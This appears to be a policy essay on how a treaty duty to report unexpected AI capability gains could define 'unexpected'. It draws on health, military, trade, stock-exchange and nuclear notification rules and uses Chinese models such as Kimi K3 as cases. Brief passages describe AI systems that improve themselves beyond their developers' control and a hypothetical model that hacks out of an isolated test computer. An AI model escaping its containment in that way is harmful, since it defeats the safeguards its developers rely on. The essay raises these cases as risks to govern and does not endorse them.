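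The cyber results may offer another clue. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of such help. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that this could explain why K3 was strong in general but weak in cyber. The filters would not explain K3's low score in mathematics, which they do not cover.

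Copying also has limits. An imitator learns from situations the stronger model got into, which do not include the imitator's own mistakes. If it has a 1% chance of departing from the stronger model's path at each step, the chance of at least one departure in a task of T steps is 1 − 0.99^T, which is about 10% for 10 steps and 63% for 100. Unlike a pure imitator, a model trained by reinforcement learning has practised recovering from its own errors. Taboga uses this argument to doubt that copying alone can produce a good agent. K3 came second to Fable 5 in Artificial Analysis' test of long office projects, which suggests that Moonshot did more than imitate. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the testing company Arena, likewise told The Information that K3 challenged the idea that Chinese models advance simply by distillation.

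Even if distillation helped a great deal, K3 would still be as capable as the tests found, so anyone who had expected a weaker model would still have been wrong about what Moonshot could release. They might have been right about what it could build unaided. That distinction matters for the next forecast, because a laboratory that depends on a leader's output will probably fall further behind if the leader cuts off access, while one that relies on its own methods will not. But a forecast of what a rival will soon possess has to include whatever it can copy. American analysts in the 1940s gave too little weight to Soviet espionage, which helped the Soviet Union build a working bomb that borrowed from the American one.

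### Who was surprised, and about what

Sorting the two episodes by domain gives different answers for the same model.

| Model and domain | Frontier surprise | Rival surprise |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, general capability | None | Large for anyone who thought China was years behind |
| DeepSeek R1, mathematics and science | None, as it was about level with o1 | Yes for many investors and technology executives |
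| Kimi K3, general capability | None | About three months for anyone who expected a gap of eight; none for anyone who expected three to six |
| Kimi K3, front-end coding | Small | Yes, since no Chinese model had led this ranking before |
| Kimi K3, hard mathematics | None | None evident |
| Kimi K3, cyber | None | None evident, though K3 set a record for open-weight models |

The table omits DeepSeek's low costs because capability forecasts do not cover them. The low costs surprised investors more than anything else about DeepSeek, but Amodei says they did not surprise him.

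Front-end coding is the only domain here in which a Chinese model took a record. K3 was rated 1,679 and Fable 5 was rated 1,631. If the ranking uses the usual scale for such ratings, voters would prefer K3's web page to Fable's about 57% of the time. That is a modest advance, so most of the surprise was that a Chinese developer had made it.

Epoch AI's index can be used to estimate the size of the surprise in general capability. The frontier's trend line passed K3's score of 157.3 in early February, a little over five months before K3 came out. That gap is within the three to six months Bessent had given in April, yet five days after K3's announcement he was talking about sanctions. He spoke about theft, so his concern may have been how Moonshot had reached that level. But a Chinese official who had relied on his April figure to predict his reaction would have been misled.

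### Whether expectations adjusted after DeepSeek

Some expectations clearly adjusted after January 2025. Few people in 2026 still spoke of a lead of several years. Investors also seem to have become used to cheap Chinese models. DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, and it now costs $0.87 per million output tokens. Markets reacted less to it than they had to R1, according to Gordon. In November 2025, CAISI had named an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, as the most capable Chinese model so far and noted that more Chinese companies were reaching that level. Readers of that evaluation had no reason to be surprised that the next shock came from Moonshot.

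Much of the shock in July came from a change in how the models were measured. Axios compared CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek's latest model was eight months behind with K3's rankings on Arena, which depend on users' votes. CAISI's tests include cyber, where Chinese models are weak, so K3 would probably have looked further behind on those tests than on Arena, even if nothing had changed since April.

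scaling01's figures show how much the scale matters. K3's lag of four to five months on Epoch AI's index shrinks to between 1.2 and 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis'. More than half the weight of the second index goes to agent tasks and short coding problems, which suited K3. Take an official who expected eight months and had, for illustration, a standard deviation of two. A gap of five months or less would have had a probability of about 7%, which is as surprising as four heads in a row. A gap of a month and a half or less would have had a probability of about 1 in 1,700, or nearly eleven heads in a row. The official would be right to be mildly surprised by the first result. The second would mostly show that the forecast and the outcome were on different scales.

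The timing of the measurement also made the gap look smaller, because a follower is closest to the leaders on the day it releases a model and then falls back until its next release. A few days after K3 appeared, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which went to the top of Artificial Analysis' ranking. By mid-September K3 had dropped from third place to ninth, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). No public evidence supports the suggestion by some commentators that American companies keep finished models in reserve for such moments.

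Amodei's record is the hardest to interpret. He was calm about DeepSeek and, by Gordon's account, off by about six months on K3. This doesn't necessarily show that he failed to learn from the first episode, because he explained why DeepSeek was on trend only after it had happened, when anyone can claim to have expected a result. He gave his view about the next Chinese advance beforehand, when it could still turn out wrong. Nobody can now check what he would have predicted for V3 in November 2024.

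## Whose expectations count in existing duties to notify

Under a duty to report unexpected AI gains, a government deciding whether to send a notice would have to establish what somebody had expected beforehand. Existing rules on disease outbreaks, troop movements, imports and company profits raise the same difficulty, because they depend on whether something was unusual, unforeseen or different from what people expected. Their drafters had to settle whose expectations to use as the baseline and, separately, who decides whether an event departs from it. They made different choices, which have led to different problems.

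### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations of 2005 require a state to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of any event on its territory that may become a public health emergency of international concern, whatever the cause. National authorities have 48 hours to assess a report of an urgent event and, if it qualifies, must notify WHO within 24 hours of that assessment (Pan American Health Organization, 2023). The duty applies to all 194 WHO member states, each of which appoints a National Focal Point to do the reporting (Anema, Druyts and colleagues, 2012, *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*).

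The test is in Annex 2 of the Regulations. WHO's *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events* is a flowchart with four questions:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

A state must notify if it answers yes to at least two of the four questions. If it answers yes to fewer than two, it does not notify for the time being and reassesses when it knows more. Only three of the six possible pairs include the question about surprise. A state therefore never has to notify only because an event is unexpected, and it must report a serious outbreak that threatens to cross a border even if everyone expected it.

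The baseline for "unusual or unexpected" is largely local. WHO's nonbinding *Examples for the Application of the Decision Instrument* count an event as unusual if it is out of the ordinary for the area, season or population, or if patients become sicker than doctors would expect. A disease is unexpected if the country had already eliminated it or had never reported it. Seriousness also depends partly on whether the number of cases or deaths is large for the place, time or population. Fifty cases of malaria in a week would be ordinary in many West African cities during the rainy season, but not in Oslo. The main exception is an event with an unknown cause, since a new pathogen would be unusual in any country.

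A state must notify WHO of even a single case of smallpox, wild-type polio, severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) or human influenza of a new subtype, whether or not anyone expected it. Annex 2 declares any such case unusual or unexpected, so a country where wild polio still circulates must report each new case even though local doctors expect more. If an event involves a disease on a second list, which includes cholera, pneumonic plague and yellow fever, the state must go through the four questions but may still answer no.

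For everything else, the notifying state's own expectations count. In Britain, the focal point and the health agency's disease experts together make the first judgement of an event's likely international impact, according to UKHSA's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*. That judgement does not depend on how surprised a foreign health ministry would be. This arrangement makes sense because local officials know best what is normal in their own country. But the fourth question concerns travel and trade restrictions, and the prospect of these restrictions tempts a government not to report an outbreak.

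WHO can check to some extent, because it may take reports from other sources into account and then ask the state to verify them. According to WHO's timeline of the Covid-19 outbreak, its China office found a notice about the first cluster of pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission on 31 December 2019. WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information the next day and received some on 3 January. The original Regulations said that a state "may" keep WHO advised of events that fall short of the test or that officials know too little about to assess. Amendments in a text from the Council of the EU change "may" to "should".

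Officials who apply Annex 2 do not always agree. *Should This Event Be Notified to the World Health Organization?* (Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues, 2011) reports a 2009 study that invited the focal points of 193 countries to apply it to ten invented events. About 74% replied. A majority would have notified WHO of six of the events, and the median majority was 80%. On the other four, the median majority was only 55%, so the officials were almost evenly divided.

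Compared with the experts, the officials tended to err toward notifying. For the five events the panel considered notifiable, a median of 82% of focal points agreed with it. For the five it did not, the median was 51%, so about half the officials would have sent a notice the experts thought unnecessary. These figures cover the whole decision, so we can't tell from them how much of the disagreement came from the word "unexpected". Haustein and colleagues recommended clearer definitions and more guidance. WHO's guidance already included worked scenarios by then, according to PAHO's *WHO guidance on Annex 2*, which dates the experts' review of the guidance to October 2008.

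A study of emerging diseases, *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2012), found the same tendency. Annex 2 correctly identified 95.6% of the events that were of international concern, but it correctly ruled out only 38% of those that were not. Only about 36% of the events it selected were of real concern, so nearly two notices in three would have been needless. Real officials would probably do better, because they would set aside the least likely events before applying Annex 2. The study also defends the imbalance because a missed epidemic does far more harm than a wasted notice, which is how Rovetta reasoned about the metal detector. However, it considers the false alarms tolerable only while the total number of notices stays low.

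### Unusual military activity

Under the Vienna Document 2011, the receiving state's expectations count. The document sets out military transparency measures adopted by all 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). Most of these measures use numerical thresholds. For example, a state must announce an exercise in advance if it involves at least 9,000 troops or 250 battle tanks. Paragraph 16, on risk reduction, instead covers "unusual and unscheduled" activities of military forces outside their normal peacetime locations, if the activities are militarily significant and another state is concerned about them.

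The worried state may send a request for explanation, and the other state must reply within 48 hours. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the worried state can ask for a meeting between the two, which other interested states may attend, and then for a joint meeting of all the participating states. The worried state doesn't need anyone's permission to start the procedure. As the US Mission to the OSCE has stressed, there is also no minimum number of troops or weapons for using it.

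Ukraine used it twice over Russian forces near its borders and in occupied Crimea.

| Step | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine requests an explanation | 7 April | 11 February |
| Russia's reply | 9 April; too formal and too thin, in Ukraine's view | Late and without substance, in Ukraine's view |
| Meeting with Russia and interested states | 10 April; 39 states took part, without Russia | Ukraine asked for 15 February; Russia refused to attend |
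| Joint meeting of all participating states | 14 April | 18 February |

The record of the April meeting, OSCE's *81e séance (spéciale) commune du Conseil permanent et du Forum* (2021), contains both sides' statements. Russia's delegation said that the activity was usual and planned, that it belonged to the last phase of the winter training period, and that Russia had undertaken nothing significant enough to require a report. It defended its thin answers as matching the credibility of Ukraine's questions. It also argued that the truly unusual military activity in Europe was Ukraine's own campaign in the Donbas, which it said had involved up to 70,000 troops without the required notices.

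Speaking for the United States, Courtney Austrian (2021) replied in *On Russia's military activities near Ukraine's border and in Russia-occupied Crimea* that Russia had misread Paragraph 16. The paragraph also covers activities too small for the ordinary reporting duty, so Russia could not defend itself by saying that no report was due. Austrian then tried to show that the activity was unusual by comparing it with past troop levels and with Russia's announced exercise schedule. Russia had more troops on the Ukrainian border than at any time since 2014, having moved 15,000 to 25,000 of them to Crimea or closer to the border. It had also told the other states that its large Zapad exercise would take place from 10 to 16 September, so preparations for it could hardly explain the activity in April.

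The comparison with Zapad is harder to answer than the one with 2014, because Russia itself supplied the dates. A state that announces its plans cannot easily object when others use them as a baseline. The weakness of the comparison with 2014 is that it makes the build-up look familiar. Austrian pointed out that Russia had massed forces in a similar way before its operations against Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. The build-up was out of the ordinary for peacetime, but it was frightening because it resembled those earlier ones. Ukraine could be alarmed without being surprised, and "unusual" in this rule seems to mean largely "worrying".

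Russia announced a partial withdrawal later that month. Ukraine's ambassador put the earlier concentration at 110,000 troops and told the OSCE on 29 April that Russia still had not explained what the forces were for (Tsymbaliuk, 2021).

The second attempt went much the same way. BBC's *Ukraine seeks meeting with Russia within 48 hours to discuss build-up* put the number of Russian soldiers near the border at about 100,000. Ukraine asked for the activity's purpose, exact location and completion date, and for the units and equipment involved, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Triggers Risk Reduction Measure Through OSCE*. The Russian Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said that Russia was not conducting any "unusual" activities, so there were no grounds for the procedure (full answer in Embassy Life's *Response of the official representative of the Russian Foreign Ministry*).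 Interfax's *Ukraine initiates joint session of OSCE Permanent Council, Security Cooperation Forum* quotes the formal reply of 14 February to the same effect. Suspilne reported that Ukraine's Foreign Ministry dismissed a Russian letter because it had missed the 48-hour deadline and did not answer the questions. All the participating states were invited to the joint meeting on 18 February, six days before Russia invaded. The meeting lasted two hours and ten minutes (OSCE 2022).

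The two episodes reveal a flaw in the wording of paragraph 16. It lets the worried state start the procedure, but describes the activity in terms that sound like facts about the activity itself. Russia could therefore argue about whether its exercises were unusual instead of explaining them. If the paragraph had required an answer whenever another state expressed concern, Russia could still have refused, but not on that ground. Russia's conduct alone is not a fair test of the procedure, because Russia was preparing for war and had every reason to conceal it. A government with nothing to hide could have used the same 48 hours to calm its neighbours.

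Ukraine did gain something by asking, because even a refusal to answer is informative, though it tends to raise alarm. At the April meeting, Britain's delegation said that Russia's absence from the earlier consultations had only deepened its concern, and other delegations drew similar conclusions.

### Unforeseen imports

Trade law has a longer history with the problem. Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that underlies today's World Trade Organization (WTO), lets a country take back a tariff cut in an emergency. According to the WTO's *Article XIX Emergency Action on Imports of Particular Products*, imports must have increased "as a result of unforeseen developments" and of the tariff cut, and they must cause or threaten serious injury to domestic producers. The importing country must give written notice as far ahead as it can and offer to consult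 the exporters, although it may act first if delay would cause damage that is hard to repair.

Here the surprised state sends the notice, whereas under the Health Regulations the state where the event occurs sends it. Being surprised also releases the importing country from a promise, so it has a reason to understate how much it foresaw.

The first dispute was about women's fur felt hats and hat bodies, on which the United States had cut its tariff in 1947. Imports then rose substantially, and in late 1950 the United States withdrew the concession. Czechoslovakia, an exporter, complained. The other GATT members set up a working party with representatives of Belgium, Cuba, Czechoslovakia, France, Italy, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States.

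In a telegram to Washington in March 1951, Corse, the acting chairman of the American delegation, described three positions on the meaning of "unforeseen". The Americans thought it was enough that their negotiators had not foreseen the development. The Czechs replied that the negotiators should have foreseen it, given the history of the trade and the signs in 1947 that velour hats were becoming popular. The neutral members wanted an objective standard, under which a development is unforeseen if a reasonable negotiator would not have foreseen it.

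According to the WTO's account, every member of the working party except the United States agreed to the neutral members' standard. Under that standard, the development must have occurred after the negotiation, and it must be unreasonable to expect that the negotiators of the country that made the concession "could and should have foreseen" it at the time. The American alternative would have rewarded negotiators for not looking ahead, and it would have been nearly impossible to test, because a government can always say that its negotiators did not foresee a development.

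The working party then applied its standard in a way that helped the Americans. A competent negotiator should know that hat fashions change, so the change in fashion did not itself count as unforeseen. But nobody could reasonably have expected the American negotiators to predict how strongly this particular change would affect competition. Similarly, most observers expect new records on a benchmark, but not a record far above the trend.

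Corse reported that British members of the working party worried about a statement in the American documents that any serious injury constitutes an unforeseen development. If that were so, requiring an unforeseen development would add nothing, since injury is already required separately. People judging a forecast after the event can make a similar mistake, because a development with large effects can easily look like one that nobody could have predicted.

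The working party also held that the GATT members collectively could judge whether an importing country had met the conditions for invoking Article XIX. It had rejected the view, suggested at a GATT meeting in October 1951, that the importing country should decide this for itself and leave the others only a right to ask for compensation.

In practice the working party judged leniently. It gave the United States the benefit of any reasonable doubt about injury and found no conclusive evidence of a breach, according to the WTO's *Assured Life of Tariff Concessions with regard to Article XIX*. It urged the United States to watch the market and restore the concession, in whole or in part, once its withdrawal was no longer justified. The emergency measure lasted more than five years, until a renegotiation in June 1956. The review was also slow. Czechoslovakia had raised its complaint by November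 1950, and the members adopted the report the following October.

The clause has continued to cause difficulty, as the subtitle of Raychaudhuri's (2010) article, *The Unforeseen Developments Clause in Safeguards under the WTO: Confusions in Compliance*, suggests. The WTO's 1994 Agreement on Safeguards does not repeat the words "unforeseen developments", and some governments concluded that the condition had lapsed. In 1999, in disputes over Korean dairy and Argentine footwear measures, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that it still applied. In the Korean case it also explained that "unforeseen" means unexpected, which is less demanding than "unforeseeable", meaning impossible to predict. Later rulings required governments to demonstrate the unforeseen development in a report before they act, so they can no longer wait until a complaint arrives to explain what they had expected.

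### Earnings surprises

A stock exchange has an advantage over these bodies because the people whose expectations matter to it write many of them down. The Australian Securities Exchange (ASX) requires a listed company to tell the market immediately about information that a reasonable person would expect to have a material effect on its share price. Profits that differ greatly from what investors expect can qualify, and ASX's *Guidance Note 8* (2021) covers "market sensitive earnings surprises" in about ten pages. The company learns its own results first, so it has to compare them with other people's forecasts and decide whether to tell the market.

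According to Mondaq's *ASX guidance note on earnings surprises, analyst briefings*, the company can find those forecasts in three places: its own guidance to the market, forecasts by financial analysts, and its results for the previous period. These sources can lead to different expectations. Suppose a company earned $78 million last year and has given no guidance for this year. It now expects to earn $80 million, while the analysts who follow it predict $100 million on average. Its expected profit is an unremarkable 3% above last year's but 20% below the analysts' forecast.

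ASX therefore says which sources deserve more weight. Piper Alderman's *Updated guidance on continuous disclosure* explains that a company's own guidance is likely to be a more reliable indicator than analysts' forecasts. The less reliable the source, the larger the difference has to be before the company must disclose it. Under changes that ASX proposed in 2015, a gap of 5 to 10% between a company's internal projections and the analysts' consensus would not necessarily require disclosure. Gilbert + Tobin's *ASX clarifies expectations around disclosure of earnings surprises* reports an update that names 15% as the difference at which a company should make an announcement, even if it has never issued a forecast. The company in the example would have to announce its result, and in some circumstances it would have to give a figure rather than a vague warning of disappointing profits.

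Under the rule, the market's expectations are the baseline, and a hypothetical reasonable person's judgment determines how large a departure from them matters. This makes the company's task easier than a trade negotiator's, because the company can use existing forecasts, with numbers and dates, instead of reconstructing what a reasonable person would have forecast.

But a company can influence analysts' forecasts. Allens' *Proposed changes to ASX Guidance Note 8 on continuous disclosure* (2015) describes the suspicion that some companies had tried to "manoeuvre" these forecasts, privately or selectively, towards their own internal projections so that they would have nothing to disclose. If the executives in the example had quietly talked the analysts down from $100 million to $90 million, the shortfall would have been 11%, and the 15% figure would no longer have obliged them to announce it.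 Investors who hadn't heard from the analysts would still have been surprised, and those who had would have gained an advantage that the disclosure rule exists to prevent.

ASX responded by clarifying that companies need not announce small differences, which removes much of their reason for nudging analysts. The drawback is that a company may now say nothing about moderate surprises. The exchange accepts this partly because analysts' forecasts are an imperfect guide to what the market as a whole expects.

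### Nuclear accidents

The duty to notify under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident does not depend on what any observer expected. States negotiated the convention within months of the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, which the Soviet Union did not tell its neighbours about until workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. The duty arises when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for radiological safety in another state. The state responsible must then "forthwith" notify the states that are or may be physically affected, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, of the nature, time and exact location of the accident.

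This definition does not depend on what anyone expected. A reactor failure would still require notice even if engineers had predicted it for years. If no radioactive material can reach another country, the Convention makes notice voluntary, even when no expert can explain the accident.

The notifying state still has to use judgement, because the Convention sets no numerical threshold for when a release "could be of radiological safety significance". But the judgement concerns something physical, so other states can check it with their own instruments, as the Swedes did, without knowing anything about the notifying state's beliefs. Annex 2's list of four diseases is similarly independent of those beliefs, as are most of the escalation criteria that Gomez and colleagues proposed for AI incidents.

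### The observers in the existing rules

The party that first judges whether something was unexpected often uses someone else's expectations as the baseline. An Australian company applies the market's expectations, and an importing country applies those of a reasonable negotiator. The table shows the two roles separately.

| Observer | Rule | Baseline | Who applies it first | Difficulty in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
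| Notifier | Health Regulations, Annex 2 | What is normal for the place, season and population | The state where the event occurs | Officials split on borderline events and tend to over-report |
| Receiver | Vienna Document, paragraph 16 | What the worried state considers unusual | The worried state, by requesting an explanation | The other state can deny that anything is unusual |
| Reasonable third party | GATT, Article XIX | What competent negotiators should have foreseen at the time | The importing state, subject to review by other members | Review is slow, and in the hat case it was lenient |
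| Published consensus | ASX Guidance Note 8 | Company guidance, analysts' forecasts or earlier results | The company | The company can steer the forecasts |
| None | Nuclear accident convention | Possible harm to another state | The state responsible for the accident | No numerical threshold for harm |

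## Arguments over which observer a duty should follow

Drafters could borrow any of these baselines for AI, but the precedents do not show which would suit it best. That depends on what a notice is for. People who mainly fear the technology have reason to judge a gain against the worldwide frontier, while those who mainly fear war between the states that have it have reason to judge the gain against what the receiving state believed. Others would rely on the notifying state's own forecasts, or those of a well-informed outsider.

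### The case for the frontier

The argument for the frontier begins with the danger of the models themselves:

1. New dangers from AI appear first in the most capable models.
2. A notification duty should warn other states of new dangers.
3. Therefore an unexpected advance in the frontier should trigger the duty.

Claude Mythos Preview fits this argument well, because foreign governments mostly wanted to know what attackers would soon be able to do. If Anthropic's employees had the finished model in late February, a notice then would have given foreign banks six more weeks to look for flaws in their software.

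Some dangers may arise only at the frontier. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe AI systems that do AI research on their own and design their successors. If this process ran ten times faster than human research, it would fit a decade of progress into a year, and they think its developers would very probably lose control of it. Other states would want to know about the first system able to do this more urgently than about the fifth.

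Premise 1 is weaker for dangers that depend on who has the model. Suppose an American company builds a model that can break into hospital networks, and lets only a few vetted customers use it. A year later, a laboratory elsewhere publishes the weights of an equally capable model. The frontier has advanced by then, so a frontier baseline would not count the second model's capability as unexpected. Yet for most hospitals the danger begins when anyone can download it. The publisher cannot take the weights back or make users keep its safeguards in place. Kimi K3 was a mild case, since it was far behind the leaders in cyber but still the best hacking model that anyone could download.

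A defender of the frontier could add a second baseline for the best model with public weights. This would cover K3, but not a stolen model or one that a government quietly passes to an ally. A treaty can name such events, as Gomez and colleagues do with leaked weights, regardless of what anyone expected.

Another difficulty is that the first state to reach a new level has the most to lose by reporting it. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) point out that even a proof of concept can draw rivals into a race. Their example is South Africa, which secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 and so avoided a race with its rivals. American physicists published their findings on nuclear fission until about 1940, when a bomb began to look achievable and they started to conceal their results.

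This objection does not refute the premises, because they concern what states ought to report, whether or not they will. But it makes the duty hard to negotiate. The United States, the only country that would have had anything to report so far, would be promising to tell its main rival about its most surprising systems and could expect little in return.

### The case for the receiving state's expectations

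A different argument begins with the danger of war:

1. War can result from sudden or hidden shifts in relative power.
2. Whether a shift is sudden or hidden depends on what the rival believed beforehand.
3. Therefore a gain that exceeds the receiving state's expectations should trigger the duty.

Political scientists have worked out the first premise in detail. War destroys lives and wealth, so two states could in principle always do better by dividing whatever they disagree about roughly in proportion to their strength. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why rational governments sometimes fail to do so. A government may know more about its own strength than its rival does and have a motive to misrepresent it, or it may be unable to commit itself to a bargain that it will want to break once it has grown stronger.

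The commitment problem can lead to preventive war, in which a state attacks a rival now because the rival is becoming more powerful. In Fearon's model, two states disagree over something worth 1 a year to whoever controls all of it. Each year State A, which is rising, demands a share, and State B either accepts or fights. The winner of a war keeps everything permanently. A would win with probability p₁ this year and a higher probability p₂ in later years. War reduces B's payoff by c. B values a benefit next year at δ times the same benefit now, where δ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

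From next year, A will demand as much as B would concede rather than fight, which is p₂ + c(1 − δ) a year. A can offer B everything this year, but it cannot credibly promise to be modest later. B therefore does better by attacking now if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Suppose A's current chance of winning is 0.5, δ is 0.9 and war would reduce B's payoff by 2. Permanent control of everything is then worth 10, so attacking now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 to B. The table shows what B can expect from peace if A makes the most generous offer it can this year.

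| A's chance of winning from next year | A's yearly demand from next year | Value of peace to B | Value of attacking now to B | B's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 3.70 | 3 | Peace |
| 0.55 | 0.75 | 3.25 | 3 | Peace |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 2.80 | 3 | Attack |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.90 | 3 | Attack |

The cut-off is just under 0.58, so a feared rise of eight percentage points in A's chance of victory is enough to make attacking worthwhile for B. As Fearon stresses, a declining state in this position fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, so B can have reason to attack even if it doesn't expect A to attack it.

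In Fearon's model, states can see the shift coming. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts come from a state's own military investments, which its rivals may not be able to see. If the rivals can see the investments perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from making them, and peace lasts. If they can't, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and present its rivals with the result. The rivals know this, so they may strike without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

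B might attack on little evidence. In a variation on the example above, suppose B thinks A is either staying at 0.5 or secretly working to reach 0.7. Peace is worth 3.70 to B in the first case and 1.90 in the second. The expected value of peace falls below 3, the value of attacking, once B puts the chance of a secret programme above 39%. At 45%, B would attack even though A probably has no such programme.

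Suppose states now have a duty to report, and B believes that notices and its own monitoring together would have revealed a real programme six times out of ten. If neither has revealed one, B's estimate of the probability of a secret programme falls from 45% to about 25%, and peace is again the better choice. A duty could therefore reassure a rival even if no state ever sent a notice, provided the rival had some way to detect violations.

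Hendrycks and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI. They argue that states will deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage the attempt, a situation they call mutual assured AI malfunction. Attacks could range from covert tampering with a training run to missile strikes on data centres. In their account, a state can expect to lose its project if any rival believes, even mistakenly, that the project poses an unacceptable risk, which supports premise 2. They therefore want inspections, so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs consumer services.

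*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that such deterrence could escalate into military conflict. The paper also argues that deterrence would become dangerously unstable if AI projects grew very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, because ballistic strikes would be the only threat left. If this is right, mistakes about a rival's progress are even more dangerous, and states have more reason to want notices that could correct them.

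But premise 2 doesn't hold for every preventive war. In the table, B attacks at 0.6 or 0.7 even if it has expected those figures for years. Fearon emphasises that preventive war can happen when both sides agree about relative power. An accurate notice would not prevent such a war and could cause one. If B expected 0.55 and the notice convinced it that the figure would be 0.7, attacking would become its better choice.

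The shift must also be in the future. Once A has become stronger, B's chances in a war have already fallen, and B has nothing left to prevent. A Chinese AI model five months behind the frontier instead of eight would therefore give the United States a preventive motive only if Americans took it as a sign of further gains that would change the military balance. Governments can rarely be sure of that. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that must estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities, and finds that older models overpredict war because they omit this uncertainty.

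Even when misjudgement is the real danger, the notifying state cannot compare a gain with secret estimates it has never seen. Before K3, Chinese officials could read what Bessent and CAISI had said about the gap, but not what American intelligence agencies told the president. A declared estimate would give them a number to compare the gain with, though the declaring state might have reasons to misstate it.

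The burden would also fall on whichever state its rivals had underestimated. In 1949 the Soviet Union would have owed the United States a notice largely because American analysts had misjudged the Soviet uranium supply. Rivals would have to tell a government more if its intelligence was worse, which seems unfair and would reward states for neglecting analysis.

However, a rival's mistake can hurt a state more than correcting it would. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while Japan's chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked immediately. Russia refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria because it thought Japan would not dare to fight. Most historians think Japan would have accepted a compromise. Japan would have gained from correcting Russia's mistake, but the Russians had no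 reason to believe a mere announcement, and Japan would have made winning harder by explaining how it planned to win.

An AI developer can sometimes avoid this problem because a rival's experts can test its model, which nobody could do with the Japanese army in peacetime. A notice would be more convincing if the developer offered a few days of supervised access instead of just a statement. That access might also show the rival which weaknesses to exploit, so states would probably offer it more readily for commercial models than for military ones.

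Finally, a duty that follows the receiving state's expectations treats catching up as an emergency. DeepSeek and Moonshot were catching up, as companies that are behind normally try to do. If China agreed to report such launches through an incident channel, it would be accepting that its companies' progress is a hazard in itself, so it would probably refuse to sign.

A state that catches up with the frontier could raise the risk for everyone. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that decide whether to deploy a risky technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state uses the technology only if it catches up. This is a reason to report the catch-up whether or not a rival foresaw it, so it only indirectly supports a baseline of surprise.

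### The case for the notifying state's own expectations

The state where the gain occurs might instead use its own forecast, or its developer's:

1. Only the notifying state and its developers have the facts about a new system when they first test it.
2. A system that exceeds its makers' forecast may also be one that they cannot fully control.
3. Therefore a gain that exceeds the notifying state's own expectations should trigger the duty.

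AI developers are often unsure what their work will produce. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) observe that AI teams know their own resources but not how hard the problem is or which approach will work. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) still find that nobody can say with certainty how a model will act in situations unlike its training.

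Surprise is linked to control because developers design their precautions for the model they expect. Suppose engineers believe a new model cannot break out of the isolated computer they test it on, so they connect that computer to the company's network. If the model is much better at hacking than they forecast, the precaution fails. Foreign governments would want to know about this failure even if the model was no better than one they already knew about.

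The objection to basing the duty on the developer's own forecast is that a developer that expects its gains never has to report them. Suppose the frontier's trend line predicts a score of 163, but a laboratory forecasts 170 for its own model and gets 170. The result surprises outsiders by 7 points, or half a year of normal progress, but the laboratory has nothing to report. A secret military programme that met its targets would also be exempt, and rivals fear that kind of programme most. A developer could also avoid reporting by making its forecast vague, because almost no result is improbable under a wide enough forecast.

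Surprise is an imperfect sign of weak control. A laboratory might predict a model's hacking ability to within a point and still be unable to make the model follow instructions, or it might get a higher mathematics score than it expected from a model that behaves well. Drafters worried about loss of control can make that the trigger for a duty, as Gomez and colleagues do when they ask whether the developer has a confirmed ability to stop or correct the system.

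It is also unclear whether the "notifying state's" forecast is the company's or the ministry's. If it is the company's, the government has to obtain and trust it. If it is the ministry's, a badly informed ministry will have more surprises to report than a well-informed one, and rival states may not believe that it was really surprised.

### The case for an informed outsider

The difficulties with both governments' expectations suggest using someone else's:

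1. Neither state can see the other's secret estimates, and neither can fairly judge its own surprise.
2. A competent observer could form an expectation from evidence that both states can check.
3. Therefore a gain that exceeds what such an observer would have expected should trigger the duty.

Kimi K3 would not have required a notice under this rule, because its gap on Epoch AI's index was in line with what Epoch AI had already published about open-weight models. Some American policymakers had relied on sources that estimated a longer gap, but their choice would not have obliged China to give notice.

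Those policymakers would still have been alarmed. A reasonable observer's forecast is a fair standard for deciding what a state owes, but it poorly predicts how a less reasonable or less informed government will react. The duty would therefore correct misreadings only when even a careful reader of the evidence would have misjudged the gap.

A harder question is who could serve as the observer when the best evidence is classified. An observer limited to public sources would not know about an undisclosed model or a company's secret chip purchases. A government with good spies might receive notices about gains it had foreseen, which would waste some time but do little harm. It would be worse if misleading public evidence made the observer confident that a gain would be small. But an observer who could see the secret evidence would need access to both countries' intelligence, and neither would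 readily grant that to someone the other trusted.

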